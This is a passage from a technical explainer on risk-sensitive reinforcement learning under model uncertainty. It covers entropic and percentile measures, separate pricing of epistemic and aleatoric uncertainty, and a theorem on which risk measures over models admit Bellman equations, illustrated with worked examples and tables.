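The percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst quarter of the models is. If the lowest value were 0 instead of 24, the percentile would still be 28, but the average of the worst half would fall from 26 to 14. The entropic measure gives extra weight to bad models when θ is negative and to good models when θ is positive. For θ near zero, it is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance.

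The worst case is useful only over a limited set of models. A Dirichlet posterior gives some probability to models in which the agent almost never reaches the halfway state, so the worst-case value would be 0 however much data the agent had. Robust MDPs, the standard framework for planning against the worst case, therefore use a set of plausible models, which the designer can estimate from data.

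### One risk measure for the whole return

Many risk-sensitive methods apply the risk measure to the return instead of the value. With θ = −0.1, the entropic score of the return in the two-step example is 3.5, compared with 28.5 for the value, because the return is usually 0. The return's score would still be 3.5 if the agent knew that the probabilities were exactly 0.65 and 0.45, so this score doesn't depend on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

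The entropic measure is popular because it has a Bellman equation when the environment is known. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so without discounting the score $\rho(s)$ of the return from state $s$ satisfies

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\,(r + \rho(s'))}\big]$$

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, illustrate the effect of θ with three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The last pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. (They write the parameter as β, which is 1/θ.) The scores are:

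| θ | Always 1 | 0 or 4 | Rarely 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **1** | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | **2.02** | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 | **7.70** |

These scores are difficult to estimate from experience. The logarithm sits outside the expectation, so a single sampled transition gives a biased estimate, and the exponentials make training unstable. Granados and colleagues instead learn a model of the environment and a distorted copy of it, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by $e^{\theta \times \text{score}}$ and rescaled. With θ = −0.01, an agent at the halfway state of the mean model would plan as if its chance of winning were 23% instead of 45%. The agent also receives a penalty for the distance between the two models, which keeps the copy from drifting too far.

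They tested the method on three simulated robots, adding random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in part of the space. Over ten seeds, the agent learned to avoid the noisy part, and it learned faster and reached higher returns than three other risk-sensitive methods. These tests covered only noise, so they don't show how the agent would behave where its model was wrong.

### Separate prices for ignorance and noise

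Depeweg and colleagues use the split from their neural network with a latent variable to charge for the two uncertainties separately. Their agent minimises cost from a fixed dataset. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $C$ the total cost and $W$ the network's weights, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_t \sqrt{k_e^2\,\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid W]\big) + k_a^2\,\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_t \mid W)\big]}$$

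where $k_e$ is the price of epistemic variation and $k_a$ the price of aleatoric variation.

Only one step pays a reward in the two-step example, so the epistemic and aleatoric variances are again 15.69 and 2,053.75. Written as a reward to maximise, the score is 25.3 with $k_e = 1$ and $k_a = 0$, −16.1 with $k_e = 0$ and $k_a = 1$, and −16.2 with both equal to 1, which is the traditional criterion. Under the traditional criterion, uncertainty about the model therefore lowers the score by only about 0.2.

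The epistemic term is also related to model bias, which Depeweg and colleagues define as the sum over steps of the squared difference between the average cost the model predicts and the average cost in the real system. If the true weights are a draw from the posterior, the expected bias equals the sum of the epistemic variances. Penalizing epistemic variation therefore steers the policy towards states where the model's predictions should be accurate.

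As with exploration bonuses, adding standard deviations over steps overstates independent noise but not an error that shifts every step alike, so in long episodes the criterion penalizes noise too heavily relative to model error. Depeweg and colleagues chose the sum because low risk at every step guarantees low total risk, but not vice versa.

The criterion was tested on two simulators, an industrial benchmark and a modified wind-turbine simulator. The data came from an existing controller with little randomness, so large parts of the state space were missing.

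On the industrial benchmark, a policy that ignored both risks had high model bias and a high real cost. In rollouts from one starting state, its real costs drifted away from the predicted ones after about 20 steps. A policy with $k_e = 4$ and $k_a = 0$ had real costs close to the predictions and a lower total cost. Raising $k_e$ further reduced the bias but increased the cost. The best trade-offs between bias and cost had $k_a = 0$, and penalising noise made the results worse. A simpler baseline, which penalised distance from the nearest training data, showed the same pattern with worse trade-offs.

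On the wind turbine, the best trade-offs had $k_a = 7.5$. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence strongly affects cost in the noisy regions. No single setting suited both systems, which supports weighting epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. However, the researchers compared the settings by running each policy in the true simulator, which an operator who has only logged data can't do.

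Depeweg and colleagues optimise the objective by gradient descent through simulated rollouts, so they don't need a Bellman equation for the risk term. They keep the weights fixed within each rollout.

### One fixed model, or a new one at every step

Whether a risk-aware objective has a Bellman equation depends on whether the model is fixed or redrawn at every step. Benyamine and colleagues call these the static and resampled cases.

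Suppose an agent has two attempts to open a door with a left and a right button, only one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the working one. If the working button stays the same, an agent that remembers its first attempt can always open the door by switching buttons if the first one fails. An agent without memory does best by picking at random each time, which succeeds 75% of the time. If the working button is redrawn before each attempt, every strategy succeeds 75% of the time, with or without memory.

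When the transition probabilities are redrawn, the agent can average over models by planning in the mean model as if it were the real environment. This works because the expected value of the next state is linear in those probabilities.

When the probabilities are fixed, optimising the average over models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Benyamine and colleagues credit the proof to a 2007 thesis by Le Tallec, which shows that the problem is hard even with two equally likely models. Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that percentile optimisation is also NP-hard for general distributions over models. It is unknown whether optimising conditional value at risk or the entropic measure over fixed models is NP-hard.

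Approximate methods exist for maximizing the average. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) repeatedly adjust the weights of the models and improve the policy by dynamic programming. The policy never gets worse between rounds, and the procedure ends at a local maximum, which may not be the best policy overall. They prove that it does at least as well as earlier dynamic programming algorithms.

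### The theorem

In 2026 Benyamine and colleagues worked out exactly which risk measures over models obey a Bellman equation. Let $P$ be the uncertain transition probabilities, $V_P(s)$ the value in the model with those probabilities, and $V_\rho(s) = \rho(V_P(s))$ the score that the risk measure $\rho$ gives to state $s$. Dynamic programming needs the scores to satisfy

$$V_\rho(s) = \rho\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V_\rho(s')\Big)$$

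so that the agent can compute today's score from tomorrow's. The theorem has four premises:

- The score depends only on the distribution of the value. Two policies with the same distribution get the same score, whichever models produce the high and low values.
- The score is not the same for every distribution.
- The score is monotone. If one policy is worth at least as much as another in every model, its score is at least as high.
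- The equation holds in every task with finitely many states and actions, whatever the rewards and discount factor, as long as the uncertainty is independent across states and the set of possible models has no gaps (any mixture of two possible models is also possible).

If the model is fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy all four premises. If the model is redrawn at each step, the mean also satisfies them. Both results hold whether the equation must evaluate every fixed policy or only find the best one.

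The fourth premise is demanding, but weakening the restrictions on the tasks would only make it stricter. Even the worst case needs independence across states. Suppose that in the two-step example δ = 0.7 always came with β = 0.4, and δ = 0.6 with β = 0.5. The possible values would be 28 and 30, so the worst case would be 28, but the recursion would combine the lower δ with the lower β and give 24. A measure that fails the theorem can still have a Bellman equation in a particular task, as the mean does in the ordinary two-step example, where no state repeats.

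Most of the proof uses a single task, in which the agent moves to one of two states with independent, uncertain values. For illustration, suppose the agent gets there by a fair coin flip with known odds and no discounting, and each state is worth 50 or 40 with equal probability. From the start, the policy is worth 50, 45 or 40, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The middle column below scores that distribution directly. The right column scores each of the two states first and then applies the Bellman equation:

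| Risk measure | Score of the start | Score by recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 40 | 40 |
| Mean | 45 | 45 |
| Best case | 50 | 50 |
| Percentile, 75% | 45 | 40 |
| Average of the worst half | 42.5 | 40 |
| Entropic, θ = −0.1 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 41.5 | 40 |

The last four measures fail because good luck in one state can offset bad luck in the other, and a recursion that has reduced each state to one number can't represent this.

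Using such tasks, Benyamine and colleagues prove that any measure with a Bellman equation must equal the value itself when that value is certain, double when all values double, and add up over independent quantities. This proof needs only the first two premises and the recursion. If the measure is also monotone, a result by Mu and colleagues (2024) implies that it is a mixture of entropic measures with different θ. The doubling rule leaves only θ = 0 (the mean) and θ = ±∞ (the best and worst cases). A further condition on products of independent quantities rules out mixing these three.

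The mean is also excluded when the model is fixed, because it does not always satisfy the Bellman equation. In the earlier task with a single repeating state, the average value is 2.56, but inserting 2.56 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 2.15.

Benyamine and colleagues also prove a version that replaces monotonicity with continuity, meaning that a small change in the distribution's quantiles changes the score only slightly. The worst and best cases aren't continuous, because a tiny probability of a terrible model can change the worst case completely. Under this version's conditions, dynamic programming can optimize only the mean when models are redrawn, and no objective when they are fixed.

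### Mean plus λ standard deviations

The λ objective depends only on the distribution of the value and isn't constant, so it meets the first two premises, but it isn't monotone for any nonzero λ. With λ = −1, a policy worth 10 in a tenth of the models and 0 in the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores −2. This is lower than the score of 0 for a policy that is always worth 0, even though the first policy is at least as good in every model.

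The theorem's conclusion still holds for the λ objective, even though the objective violates the monotonicity premise, because the requirement that scores add over independent quantities doesn't rely on monotonicity. Standard deviations don't meet this requirement. If two independent quantities have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5, not 7. The λ objective therefore has no general Bellman equation, whether the model is fixed or redrawn. Using the variance instead doesn't help, since doubling all values quadruples the variance.

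This is consistent with the exact recursion of Luis and colleagues, which applies to a fixed policy. Under their assumptions, the average value and the value variance each obey their own recursion, and an agent can combine the two results at the end. The problem arises when the agent uses the combined score to choose actions state by state.

Suppose the agent starts with a fair coin flip whose odds it knows. Tails leads to state B, which is worth 60 or 20 whatever the agent does. Heads leads to state A, where the agent can take a safe action worth 44 or an uncertain one worth 53 or 43. All the uncertain values are independent, and each has two equally likely outcomes. With λ = −1:

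| | Safe action at A | Uncertain action at A |
|---|---|---|
| Score at A | **44** | 48 − 5 = 43 |
| Score at the start | 42 − 10 = 32 | 44 − 10.3 = **33.7** |

No single policy is best from both A and the start. An agent at A should take the safe action, but an agent at the start should plan to take the uncertain action at A, because most of its uncertainty comes from B and the extra uncertainty at A hardly changes the total.

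Luis and colleagues optimise the objective on grids by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. In this example it takes the safe action, which scores 1.7 less from the start than the best policy. When the objective is optimistic, with λ = 1, and the safe action is worth 52, policy iteration takes the uncertain action at A, though the safe one scores higher from the start.

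For objectives that have a Bellman equation, Benyamine and colleagues prove that policy iteration never makes the policy worse and that its error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. Neither guarantee extends to the λ objective. Luis and colleagues stop after a maximum number of steps if the policy hasn't converged. QU-SAC has the same problem, because it trains its policy to maximise the score at each sampled state, not the score from the start.

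An exploring agent can use an imperfect bonus, and the good results on the grids suggest that the inconsistency did little harm there. But when a negative λ sets the level of caution for a whole treatment plan, the resulting policy may not have the best score at the first visit.

### Ways around the theorem

Benyamine and colleagues rule out Bellman equations over the original states, not other ways of optimising the same objectives. They point to three.

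In a known environment, risk measures on the return can be optimized by dynamic programming if the agent enlarges the state. For conditional value at risk, adding the reward collected so far is enough to recover a Bellman equation. Adding the current risk level instead is enough to evaluate a fixed policy, but not to find the best one. The entropic measure with discounting needs only the current time step, because discounting changes the effective θ at each step. For uncertain models, a suitable enlarged state is still only a possibility.

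The agent can also follow the gradient of the objective, as Depeweg and colleagues do. This requires only gradient estimates, so it works for the λ objective or for separate weights on epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the best policy may need memory, as the door example shows, and a network whose only input is the current state can't represent such a policy.

Finally, the agent can use a nested risk measure, which applies the risk measure again at every step. This restores the Bellman equation by changing the objective. Most of the nested scores, in the right-hand column of the coin-flip table, are more cautious than the original ones. In the earlier task with ten coin flips and 1,024 independent prizes, if each prize is worth 50 or 40, the value at the start is almost certainly close to 45, but nesting the average of the worst half gives 40. The nested score also depends on when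 rewards arrive, so it is hard to explain to the person who has to choose the level of caution. If the nested measure is the mean minus a standard deviation, each step is still not monotone, and the usual convergence proofs need monotonicity.
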